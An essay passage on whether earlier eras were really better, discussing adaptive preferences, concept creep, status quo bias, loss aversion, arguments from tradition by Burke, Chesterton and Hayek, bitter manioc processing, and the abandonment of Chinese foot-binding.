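Even a judge with a perfect memory would judge from some point of view. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, asks whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. The basketball player's life would require more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy than Nebel has, so the two versions of him might answer differently. Nebel is inclined to let a person's actual attitudes count. On that view, a woman whose character was formed in the 1940s may be right that those years suited her better, and her granddaughter may be right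 that the 2020s suit her. They disagree only if each claims that her own era was better for people in general.

### Preferences that fit what was available

One could discount the judgments of people who had learned to like what they were stuck with, instead of looking for better judges. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what a person can get or is used to. The fox doesn't notice its desires changing, unlike a Buddhist who sets out to want less.

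In *Sour Grapes*, Elster criticizes the utilitarian view that an arrangement is good if it gives people what they want. On this view, he points out, the fox loses nothing by being kept from grapes he thinks are sour. If people's preferences adapted completely to whatever they had, any arrangement would satisfy them, good or bad, so their satisfaction would be no guide to which one to choose.

The economist Amartya Sen describes a hopeless beggar and a dominated housewife who have come to want less in order to cope. If many wives in 1950 had adapted like this, a survey finding them content would be weak evidence that marriage was good for them. But people today may also have adapted, for instance to long commutes or to seeing little of their neighbours.

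Someone who longs for 1975 wants what they can't have, unlike the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In this one respect the wish to go back is less suspect than contentment with the present, which may be an adjustment to what is available. But a preference can outlast the conditions that produced it. A woman who learned in 1955 not to want a career may miss the years when nobody expected her to have one.

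The philosopher Dale Dorsey, whose argument Nebel discusses, considers which adapted preferences we should discount. In his example, Erin trains for years as a dancer, fails, becomes a painter and brings herself to prefer painting. Dorsey denies that her new preference makes a great painter's life better for her than a great dancer's. His principle is that what is better for someone can't depend on which option they are more likely to get.

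Nebel, who thinks that preferring the status quo is sometimes rational, replies that this principle rules out too much. It may be better for the United States to keep its customary measures partly because it already uses them and switching would be expensive. Nebel would look at what the preference is for. Domination is bad for the housewife, so it is irrational for her to prefer it, however she came to have that preference. A painter's life isn't obviously worse than a dancer's, so whether Erin's preference counts depends on her reasons.

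Nebel also separates the benefits of having a preference from the merits of the thing preferred. Wanting to paint may spare Erin years of frustration, but that doesn't make painting better. Similarly, an old man who comes to accept 2025 will probably be happier for it, but his happiness is not evidence that 2025 is the better year.

Nebel's answer can be used to compare eras only if people agree about what is bad for them. Most people now agree that domination is. But a churchgoer from 1940 could say that Americans have adapted to life without religion, and that their contentment should be discounted like the housewife's. To settle this, one would have to argue about religion, because knowing how the preference arose isn't enough.

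### Goods that both standards recognise

Some things count as good by the standards of both eras. Parents in 1940 and in 2020 wanted their children to survive and did not want to be attacked in the street. Children are much more likely to survive now, and a person with the morals of 1940 can admit this without giving up any of them.

Freedom from violence is harder to compare, because the answer depends on which past year one picks. American violent crime is still well above its 1960s level, but Astral Codex Ten notes that it is lower than in 1990, and that there is less homicide than in 1900. The United States also imprisons people at three to four times the rate of the 1960s, partly because sentences are harsher. Some of those prisoners would otherwise be attacking people, so the crime rate makes the population look more peaceful than it is. This matters when judging whether people have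 become better, though it may not matter to someone who cares only about being safe.

This method leaves out anything that only one of the standards values. Still, it forces people to say how much they would give up for those things. Anyone who prefers 1940 as a whole for its churches and families has to say that these mattered more than the lives of the children who died. Few people would say that. Most are more likely to claim that Americans could have kept the churches and families while medicine improved, which is a different and more plausible complaint.

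### When the category itself widens

A shared good is a poor measure if people change what its name covers. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional and repeated aggression by children against someone weaker. According to *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, the word has since expanded to include behavior by adults at work, leaving someone out, online messages, and acts that are unintentional or happen only once. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls such widening "concept creep."

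Applying a different standard to each era can make a fall look like a rise. Suppose a town had 100 severe and 300 mild cases of bullying in 1975, and has 50 severe and 200 mild ones now. Severe cases have halved, and the total has fallen from 400 to 250. But someone who counts only the severe cases for 1975, as people did then, and both kinds for today will see a rise from 100 to 250.

People can widen a category simply because clear examples of it become rare. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect in seven experiments. In one, 48 Harvard students looked at 800 computer-generated faces for half a second each and judged whether each person was a threat. For some students, half the faces came from the threatening end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200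 faces. As threatening faces became rare, this second group began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. The first group's judgements didn't change.

Another 84 students acted as an ethics committee and judged 240 proposed experiments. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. In versions with blue and purple dots, neither a warning that blue dots would become rarer nor a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students prevented the effect. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and students called fewer dots blue.

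People tend to broaden their idea of a problem as it becomes rarer. Levari and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why most people think the world is getting worse despite large falls in violence and infant mortality. The effect can also work in reverse, so people in a violent decade may overlook things that would shock people in a calm one. Each decade's own account of how violent it was is therefore a poor basis for comparison.

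Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% and analysed the answers of 51 people online. Participants again widened their idea of blue, but narrowed it when they were told after each answer whether it was right. Two further experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* also reproduced the colour effect. However, in March 2026 a researcher wrote on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page that a student's online attempt had failed. McDonagh (2025) showed people happy and angry faces and found that their bias towards seeing anger was the same whether 25% or 75% of the faces were angry. Judging faces is closer to judging people in real life than judging coloured dots is, though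 this study wasn't a direct replication.

The finding about feedback probably favours applying the effect to eras, since people aren't told whether a remark they found insulting really was an insult. The time scale is a bigger worry, because an experiment with a few hundred faces in one sitting can't show what happens over fifty years. Albrecht and Spektor point out in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) that it is unclear whether people's categories change lastingly or only while they are looking at a particular run of examples.

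Shifting standards can also hide a real change. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* explains that the meaning of a rating on a labelled scale depends on what the rater uses for comparison. A dog may be big for a pet but not for a mammal. If Americans had become ruder since 1965 and had come to expect less courtesy, the same share might still tell pollsters that people treated them with respect. The unchanged answers that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected could therefore hide a decline, or an improvement if expectations had risen along with behaviour.

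Widening a category isn't always a mistake. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes a common view, often associated with the left, that people have begun to notice harms they used to tolerate, and another, often associated with the right, that people have become over-sensitive. Levari and colleagues take no side. But anyone who thinks the wider idea of bullying is the right one should apply it to 1975 too, and would find a good deal of bullying that nobody called bullying at the time.

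## Why people prefer what exists and what is familiar

A person can remember two arrangements accurately, judge both by the same standard, and still favour one because they already have it. Surveys rarely reveal this, since people can usually give good reasons for liking what they have. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding what each person starts with.

### An inherited portfolio

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, some students read that they had inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and had to choose between investing in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Others read that the great-uncle had already put a significant part of the money into one of the four, and that moving it would incur almost no tax or commission.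 Each student saw only one version. The table gives the share choosing each investment.

| Investment | Great-uncle already held it | Great-uncle left only money | Great-uncle held one of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Students chose each of the four options most often when the great-uncle already held it. The groups were small (the 47% is 9 students out of 19), so Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers to six such questions and fitted a rule. If a share N of students choose an option when there is no status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83N when another option is. An option that half would choose with no status quo gets about 59% when it is the status quo. One that only a tenth would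 choose gets about 25%, two and a half times as much.

The rule affects how we should read evidence from the past. Suppose a pollster in 1975 had asked people whether they wanted to keep some arrangement of the time. The share who said yes would probably have been larger than the share who would have chosen the arrangement if it had not already been in place, and the gap would probably have been largest for the arrangements with the least merit.

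Precedent had a similar effect on students who played a water commissioner dividing a scarce supply between a town and its farmers. Some read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought, while others read 200,000 or 300,000. On average, these groups gave the town 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet respectively, so a difference of 200,000 in the precedent changed the average allocation by 47,000, or roughly a quarter as much.

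That could be sensible, since the previous commissioner may have known something about the town and the great-uncle something about bonds. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also did not pay participants and allowed only 20 to 25 minutes for the whole questionnaire, so a tired student had little reason to think hard about the alternatives.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 311 American adults and, a year later, another 316. The bias appeared again when people divided a road-safety budget, chose between college jobs and invested the inheritance, though for two of the four investments the differences were small enough to be due to chance. It hardly appeared when they chose the colour of a new car, although the students of 1988 had shown it clearly on that question. Xiao and colleagues point out that people can change the colour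 with one word to the dealer and be certain of the result. In the other questions, people could still imagine disadvantages of switching that the text hadn't ruled out. For instance, someone who already "works" at one of the colleges may assume they know their colleagues there.

If that is the reason, some of what Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured was ordinary caution about transition costs, the one-off expense and trouble of switching. But the car-colour result may instead have failed to replicate because it was a fluke. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the 1988 study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported.

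### Electricity, car insurance and mugs

People have more reason to answer questions carefully when the questions are about their own lives. In *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) surveyed Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The researchers told customers that their answers would help determine company policy. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including their current service.

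*The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) reports that 60.2% of electricity customers with reliable service ranked their own service first, and 5.7% preferred the less reliable service at a price 30% lower. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% ranked their own first, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service at a price 30% higher. The two groups had similar incomes and used similar amounts of electricity, so their tastes are unlikely to have differed this much from the start.

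Tastes may have diverged since, however. Kahneman and colleagues concede that people with frequent power cuts may have learned to cope, or found that candlelit dinners are romantic. A household that has bought lamps and a gas stove has a sound reason not to pay 30% more for electricity that never fails. People arrange their homes and habits around what they have, which makes it more worth keeping. Their preference therefore has a real basis, but they would have developed a similar preference for the other service if they had had that instead.

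Habit explains less of drivers' choices about car insurance in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Around 1990, both states offered a cheaper policy that restricted the right to sue and a more expensive one that preserved it. New Jersey made the cheaper policy the default, and Pennsylvania made the more expensive one the default. According to Xiao and colleagues, 75% of Pennsylvanians kept the full right to sue, while only 20% of New Jersey drivers paid for it. Real money was at stake, but many drivers may never have read the form, or may have taken the default as advice. When Hershey and three colleagues offered people the same two plans in an experiment, 53% kept the full right when it was the default and 23% bought it when it was not. The default made a difference of 30 points in the experiment and 55 among actual drivers, which suggests that unread forms account for part of the real difference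 but not all of it.

Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, tested whether people favour what they already have even without paperwork or years of habit to discourage a swap. He gave 76 students at the University of Victoria a coffee mug, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered to swap the mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. Another 87 students received the chocolate first and could swap it for a mug. To trade, a student only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper. A third group of 55 simply chose one or the other, and 56% of them took the mug. If starting with an item made no difference, about 56% of the first group should have kept their mugs and 44% of the second group their chocolate. Instead, 89% of the first group kept their mugs and 90% of the second kept their chocolate.

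The students may have become fond of their mugs. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, observe that keeping something out of attachment need not be a mistake, so they do not count the mug experiment as clear evidence of an error. In a related experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 56% of students who had just received a pen preferred it to two chocolate bars, compared with 24% of the other students. The owners had not rated pens as more attractive than the others did, so owning a pen apparently just made it harder to give up.

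People may also leave things as they are unless they have a good reason to change them. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) lists this inertia among several explanations that fit both status quo bias and the mug results. Laziness can't fully explain the mug results, because students who owned a mug and students who didn't filled in the same form. Kahneman and colleagues asked 77 students to say, at each price on a list, whether they would take the mug or the money. The median owner wanted $7.12 to give up the mug, while students choosing between a free mug and money switched to the money at $3.12. Inertia could still explain the gap if it means a dislike of change itself rather than of effort.

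### Counting a loss twice

Loss aversion is the best-known explanation for all these results. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, assume that people judge an option by how it differs from a reference point, the state from which they count changes as gains or losses. For a change that brings a gain G and a loss L, a simple version of their theory is:

score = G − λL

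Here λ is the weight of a loss compared with a gain of the same size, so a person with λ = 1 has no loss aversion. Kahneman and colleagues estimate that λ is about 2 for small and moderate sums of money.

Suppose a village can replace its weekly market with a supermarket. Each villager would gain cheaper food and longer opening hours, worth 100, and lose the company of market days, worth 60. If gains and losses count equally, the change is an improvement of 40. But villagers who have the market and count losses double value the change at 100 − 2 × 60 = −20, so they refuse it.

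Suppose the supermarket comes anyway and the villagers get used to it. Going back would bring a gain of 60 and a loss of 100, which scores 60 − 2 × 100 = −140, so they refuse that as well. They now measure gains and losses from life with the supermarket, although both ways of shopping are the same as before.

Loss aversion makes the villagers refuse the change when G is less than λL, and refuse to go back when L is less than λG. With λ at 2, they refuse both only if the gain is between half and twice the loss. A supermarket that brought a gain of 150 would score 150 − 120 = 30, so the villagers would accept it despite their loss aversion. If people reject a change whose gain is several times the loss, we need another explanation, such as that they don't believe the gain will come.

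In a similar case from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire, students imagined running a consulting firm that could move from an older building to a newer, better placed one, with the landlord paying for the move. They said how much more rent they would pay for the newer building. Other students imagined that the firm was already there, and said how large a rent cut would get them to move to the older one. Calculated on the same base, the newer building's advantages were worth about 10% of its rent to students who didn't have them and 22% to those who did, so students valued the advantages roughly twice as much when they stood to lose them.

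Whether the villagers are wrong to refuse the supermarket depends on whether the doubled loss is an error of judgment or a real hurt. Bostrom and Ord regard the overweighting of losses as a source of error. But if losing the market really hurts as much as a loss of 120, that hurt should count, though probably only for a limited time. Once people stop judging their situation against the market, its absence no longer feels twice as bad, while the cheaper food continues for as long as the supermarket does.

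### A reference point left in the past

Status quo bias favours the present, but loss aversion may connect it to a wish for the past. People may live under a new arrangement while still measuring gains and losses against an earlier one.

Suppose a villager switches from the market to the supermarket, gaining 100 points of benefit and losing 60, and she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. While she still uses the market as her reference point, she scores the supermarket at −20 and the market at 0. She wants the market back, although the supermarket is better by 40 if gains and losses count equally. Once the supermarket has fully become her reference point, the market scores −140 and she no longer wants to return.

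In between, when the reference point has moved a fraction s of the way, going back to the market would put her below it by 100s in food and hours and above it by 60s in company. The market then scores 60s − 200s = −140s. By the same reasoning, the supermarket scores −20(1 − s).

| How far the reference point has moved | Market | Supermarket | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | −20 | Market |
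| One eighth | −17.5 | −17.5 | Neither |
| Half | −70 | −10 | Supermarket |
| All the way | −140 | 0 | Supermarket |

Her wish for the market ends once the reference point has moved an eighth of the way. It lasts longer if the gain and the loss are closer in size. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 90, it lasts until the reference point has moved about 42% of the way. But as long as the new arrangement is better when gains and losses are weighted equally, the wish always ends before the halfway mark. A lagging reference point can therefore produce a mistaken wish to go back, but only in people who have hardly begun to get used to the new arrangement, or when the two arrangements are almost equally good.

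People may also get used to what they gained before they get used to what they lost. For a villager who now takes cheap food for granted but still misses the company, life with the supermarket scores −120, much worse than the −20 she started with. She still wouldn't go back if she thought it through, because market life would now score −200, all of it for the cheap food and hours she would lose. But if a pollster asks whether she would rather live in the time of the market, she may think only of the company and say yes. From the Ipsos and Pew results, we can't tell her apart from somebody who would accept more expensive food.

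All of this depends on how fast reference points move, and the evidence on that is limited. Knetsch's students had owned their mugs for only a few minutes, so the reference point can apparently move to a new possession almost at once. But nobody in that experiment had lost anything beforehand, and people may take far longer to stop comparing their situation with what they had before a loss.

People can use an arrangement as a reference point even when they can't keep it. Kahneman and colleagues describe a question from Tversky and Kahneman in which people imagine that a training job is ending and that they must choose between two others. Job A has limited contact with colleagues and a 20-minute commute, while Job D is moderately sociable and has a 60-minute commute. When the training job had been lonely but only 10 minutes from home, 70% chose Job A. When it had been very sociable but 80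 minutes away, 33% did so. People tried to avoid losing whatever had been good about the training job, even though it was ending in either case.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small German town that had to move because the West German government wanted to mine the lignite beneath it. The government offered to rebuild the town in a similar valley nearby, and its planners suggested scores of layouts. The townspeople picked one extraordinarily like the winding old town. Samuelson and Zeckhauser presume that this layout was inefficient, but they don't measure the inefficiency. The townspeople may have had reasons that planners would miss, such as keeping the same neighbours.

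In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its old recipe with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Nebel writes that customers objected to losing the old drink rather than to the taste of the new one. The company brought the old recipe back, and a few years later, according to Samuelson and Zeckhauser, it was outselling the new one by three to one. People kept choosing the old drink once it was back, so they really had wanted it. The blind tastings don't show that they were wrong to prefer it, because a few sips are a poor guide to what somebody wants with lunch every day.

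Some reference points are numbers that people remember. When Kahneman and two colleagues telephoned residents of Toronto and Vancouver, 63% thought it unfair for a company in a recession to cut wages by 7% when there was no inflation. Only 22% thought it unfair to raise wages by 5% when inflation was 12%, although workers would lose nearly as much purchasing power. People seem to have compared the new wage with last year's in dollars, without adjusting for inflation. Someone who compares today's house prices with what a house cost in 1975 may be doing the same.

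None of these experiments followed people for years after a real change in how they lived. The idea that someone wishes for 1975 because life in that year is still their reference point is therefore inferred from short experiments and a few anecdotes. It also doesn't explain the same wish in people born after 1975, who never had the arrangements of that year to lose.

The economists Kőszegi and Rabin propose that people measure gains and losses against what they expected to have, rather than what they do have. If so, someone who grew up expecting a steady job and a house, because their parents had both, could feel the lack of them as a loss. The experimental evidence is mixed. The theory predicts that people will be more willing to trade a mug they own if they know the experimenter will probably make them exchange it, because they already expect to lose it. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014)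 tested this prediction and rejected it. But Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, argue that such tests relied on the false assumption that everyone is loss averse. They first measured how each participant weighed gains and losses, and then found differences between participants that are consistent with the theory.

Wording can also set a reference point. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When other participants chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, only 22% did, although the outcomes were identical. The second wording led people to measure losses from a state in which nobody dies. A politician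 who promises to give people back what they have lost may have a similar effect on listeners who never had it. Presenting the same policy as a promise to take away what people have gained since 1975 would presumably win fewer votes.

### The dispute over loss aversion

In 1991 Kahneman and colleagues called loss aversion robust and important. Others have since challenged it, but the average estimate in the literature still supports the original figure. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Other reviews have found lower values.

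The villagers refuse the supermarket only if λ is above 100/60, or about 1.67. At 1.955, the change scores about −17 and they still refuse. At 1.3, it would score +22, and loss aversion would give them no reason to object.

Researchers disagree about whether loss aversion applies to small sums. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion* page summarises work by Zeif and Yechiam (2022), who reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion when they used its original method. They then ran five studies, with 2,001 participants, that presented equal ranges of gains and losses in random order, and found no loss aversion for small amounts. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* objects that such sceptics rely on a 1979 definition of loss aversion. Under the version of prospect theory that most researchers now use, a test based on that definition may not separate loss aversion from other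 factors, such as how people weigh probabilities.

This dispute matters little for the wish to go back, because a way of living is hardly a small stake. Evidence from people with more to lose suggests that loss aversion is strong but uneven. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026) reports interviews with owners and managers in an industry where losses could put a firm out of business. Of these, 74% had a λ above 1 and 30% had a λ above 3, and those with more experience tended to be more loss averse. Yet in a retail chain's staffing decisions, loss aversion was strong on slow days and disappeared on busy ones. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also found large differences between people, and evidence that not everyone is loss averse. So some villagers would welcome the supermarket from the first day, and only some of the others would keep missing the market.

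Loss aversion and inertia both predict that people will keep what they have, but only loss aversion can make them long for something they have lost. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich at the same diner every working day for 26 years. One day in 1968 he ordered chicken salad, and he had eaten it every working day since. If inertia explains his habit, he had no wish to return to ham and cheese, because inertia favors only the most recent choice. So if inertia explains most of the results of the experiments on mugs and portfolios, those experiments do little to explain why anyone wants to live as people did in 1975.

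Mood is another reason to distinguish the two preferences. Xiao and colleagues cite research linking good moods to a stronger status quo bias, perhaps because people who feel good want to keep feeling that way. Sadness makes people more nostalgic, as in the experiment with the sad story. Whether someone prefers the present or the past might therefore depend on their mood that day.

### Familiarity, existence and age

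Loss aversion requires something to lose, but people can also favour a thing simply because they know it well. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc drew attention to the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. People encounter existing arrangements more often than ones that don't exist, so the effect usually favours the status quo.

Familiarity can favour the past for people who are old enough. A woman who went to the village market every week for forty years has been there about 2,080 times. After two years of weekly trips to the supermarket, she has been there about 104 times. Her reference point may have moved to the supermarket long ago, but the market would still be far more familiar. If liking depended only on the number of visits, she could go on preferring the market for decades, whichever was better. She would like a bad market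 just as much, so her liking would be weak evidence that the market was good.

Heavy exposure to something doesn't always make people like the thing itself. On live television in 1980, Schlitz served its own beer and Budweiser in unmarked containers to 100 people who had sworn that they drank at least two six-packs of Budweiser a week. Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that between 45% and 55% of such drinkers preferred Schlitz. If drinking so much Budweiser had led them to prefer its taste, far more than half should have chosen it. They may have been guessing because they couldn't tell the two apart. Either way, their loyalty was to something other than the taste, most likely the name. Similarly, a person who misses the food or music of an earlier time may miss what they associate with it, and might not pick it out in a blind test.

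The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall, with colleagues, have proposed two further cues. People tend to assume without much thought that a thing is good because it exists, and that it is better the longer it has existed. Xiao and colleagues call these the existence and longevity biases and explain that they may work independently of mere exposure. Many things exist that a given person has never encountered, and a cook can think better of a recipe after learning that it is six hundred years old without ever having tasted it.

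When a new arrangement replaces an old one, the preference for what exists favors the new one, while the preference for what is old favors the one that ended. Suppose a market closed after three hundred years, and a supermarket opened two years ago. Children who grow up with the supermarket may assume that this is how people ought to shop. But someone who never saw the market can still be impressed by its age, so age is a more plausible source than familiarity for a young person's wish to go back.

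Nebel suggests testing whether someone prefers an arrangement because it is the status quo by asking whether they would still prefer it if they learned that it wasn't. The same test works for age. If the market's admirers learned that a tourist board had invented it in 1990 and made up its history, those who valued the company and the fresh food should want it back as much as before. Those who lost their enthusiasm had been relying on its age. That may not have been foolish, because a market that really had lasted three hundred years might have lasted by doing something well.

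## Whether long survival shows that a custom works

A custom's long survival is evidence that it works only if a harmful custom would have died out sooner. Customers can leave a market that cheats them, so such a market probably won't last three hundred years. People can't abandon laws, marriage customs and religious rules so easily. Anyone who trusts these because they are old has to explain what would have ended them if they had done harm.

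### Burke, Chesterton and Hayek

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the Irish-born politician Edmund Burke argued that each person's own stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what whole nations have built up over the ages. He used "prejudice" for beliefs and habits that people hold without having worked out the reasons. Many English thinkers, he wrote, looked for the hidden wisdom in such prejudices and seldom failed to find it. They kept the prejudices even after finding the reasons behind them, because a person with a firm habit acts at once in an emergency, while one who has to reason hesitates.

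Finding a reason for an old custom is little evidence that the custom is good, though Burke found it more reassuring. A clever person who already cherishes a custom can probably find a reason for it even if it is bad. Burke's point about experience is stronger. Governing takes more experience than anybody can gain in a lifetime, so he wanted "infinite caution" before people pulled down an institution that had served tolerably well for ages. He also said that treating institutions as an inheritance doesn't rule out improving them.

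In a 1929 passage quoted in the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down*, the English writer G. K. Chesterton describes a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and may let him destroy the fence once he can say what it is for. This rule of caution assumes only that somebody had a reason for the fence, not that the fence is good. Chesterton goes on to say, in lines quoted in *Chesterton's fence*, that the fence did not grow there and that some person thought it would be good for somebody. The rule is easier to apply to a law with an author and a date than to a custom that developed without anyone designing it, which may never have had a reason behind it.

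The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that groups with more effective rules gain people and wealth, so their rules spread even if nobody knows why they work. Cato Unbound's *The Light “Between the Lines” Is Doing All the Work* (2009) finds a tension in this account. Hayek says that better rules can be selected because people follow partly different ones, but in the next sentence he recommends submitting to rules that nobody designed. If everyone submitted, there would be nothing to select from. The essay also objects that Hayek's reasoning would protect the mistreatment of sailors, because it was part of a system of naval discipline that nobody planned.

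Hayek didn't think survival made a custom good. Reason's *The Moral Glue* quotes him as saying that cockroaches have survived too, and that understanding cultural evolution only puts the burden of proof on those who want change. He also saw no reason to expect selection among habits to produce happiness, according to a passage quoted in Regulation (2018). So even if Hayek is right about how customs spread, his theory is little help in judging whether people were happier under the old ones.

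### Bitter manioc

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example of a custom that works although its users can't say why. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon live mainly on bitter manioc (also called cassava), a root that contains enough cyanide to poison people. Women spend about a quarter of their day making it safe to eat.

In the Amazonian method that The Conversation describes, people first shred the roots on a rough board, which releases cyanide into the air. They then rinse the pulp in baskets and squeeze it by hand repeatedly, so the water carries away more of the poison. Drying or cooking removes still more. Mercier and Morin's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* describes a last step in the Tukanoan method. After the boiling, the women leave the mixture of fibre and starch for a few days before they make bread from it.

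After the steps up to boiling, anyone can notice that the manioc no longer tastes bitter or makes people sick straight away. But a little cyanide remains, and over years it can cause goitre or nerve damage. Waiting a few days removes it. A Tukanoan would have had great difficulty discovering this, because the damage is slow and the method works so well that hardly anyone sees a case. A cook who trusted only her own experience might therefore skip the wait and slowly poison her family. Henrich concludes that people keep up this last step because they trust what their ancestors did over their own experience.

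Mercier and Morin suspected that the bread simply tastes better after the wait. They asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research, and Dufour replied that the delay gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer, and takes time but little effort. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have learned to like the taste because they already made bread this way, so they suggest offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

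If taste explains the last step, the custom's survival is weaker evidence that the bread is safe. A step that improved the taste but left the cyanide in would have lasted just as well, at least if the harm appeared too slowly for anyone to connect it with the bread.

The method still gives reformers a reason for caution. An outsider might tell the women to grow sweet manioc to save themselves the work of processing. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, started from the assumption that the Tukanoans prefer the bitter kinds partly because they reliably yield more. A reader of Mercier and Morin's article also points to an outbreak of paralysis that the physician Hans Rosling investigated in 1981. Everyone in the area knew that manioc needed three days of processing. But after a terrible harvest the government was paying record prices for processed manioc, so farmers sold all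 they had, came home hungry and ate the roots raw. Cyanide epidemics are also most common where manioc is a new crop, perhaps because the plant can spread faster than the knowledge of how to prepare it.

### What has to be true for age to count

Selection can favour good customs only if people have tried alternatives. Bad results must also make people, or whole groups, less likely to keep a custom, which may not happen if the harm takes decades to appear or falls on people who have no say. And the results that keep a custom going must be ones we value. A rule that helps a tribe win wars may last for centuries while making most of the tribe miserable.

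Suppose that in each generation of 25 years, people keep 99% of useful customs and 95% of harmful ones.

| Time in use | Useful customs left | Harmful customs left | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 96% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 250 years | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 67% | 13% | 5.2 |

If a useful custom has a 0.99 chance of surviving each generation and a harmful one has a 0.95 chance, the useful custom is (0.99/0.95)ⁿ times as likely to survive n generations. This ratio is about 5 after forty generations, so a small difference in each generation becomes fairly strong evidence that a surviving custom is useful. But if people keep harmful customs just as reliably as useful ones, the ratio is always 1, and a custom's age is no evidence of whether it is useful.

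The surroundings must also have stayed much the same. If they changed so much a century ago that earlier success no longer bears on how well a custom works, only the last hundred years count, and the ratio for a thousand-year-old custom falls from 5.2 to 1.2. Large families may have made sense for a thousand years on farms where many children died, but that record is weak evidence of whether they make sense in a city with vaccines and pensions.

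### A thousand years of foot-binding

Foot-binding in China lasted about a thousand years. When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died from it. Survivors were crippled and largely housebound. By 1835 the custom affected 50% to 80% of Chinese women, depending on the place.

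Mackie thinks that footbinding began as a way for emperors and other rich men to keep their many wives and concubines from straying. Families who hoped to marry a daughter into a higher rank copied the practice, poorer families copied them, and in time parents everywhere believed that no decent man would marry a woman with natural feet. By then the custom could continue even if nobody liked it, because it had become a collective trap, in which people do something because others do, though many would prefer that nobody did. Mackie compares this to a theatre where the front row stands up and everyone behind has to stand too. They would all be more comfortable sitting, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

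To see how families can give up footbinding, suppose that each family in a district has 100 others to marry into. Natural feet are worth 1 point for every other family that has given up binding, minus a fixed 30 points because some families still insist on it. Binding is worth a fifth of a point for every other family that has given it up, because a bound daughter stands out more when fewer girls are bound. While everyone binds, each family scores 0, and a family that stops alone scores −30.

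If 32 families stop binding together, each scores 1, which is better than before. But any of them could score 6.2 by going back to binding, so they need a promise they will all keep. Suppose reformers persuade everyone that binding is 10 points worse than they thought and natural feet 5 points better. A family in the group now scores 6 with natural feet and −3.8 with binding, so it has no reason to break its promise. Families outside the group also do better with natural feet, so the rest of the district stops binding too.

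Reformers in China did much the same. From 1874, members of anti-foot-binding societies pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. One society eventually had 300,000 members. Campaigners also explained that the rest of the world did not bind feet. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, 99% of women had bound feet in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none in 1919. If people had kept the custom for a thousand years because they found it good, it would hardly have disappeared in twenty.

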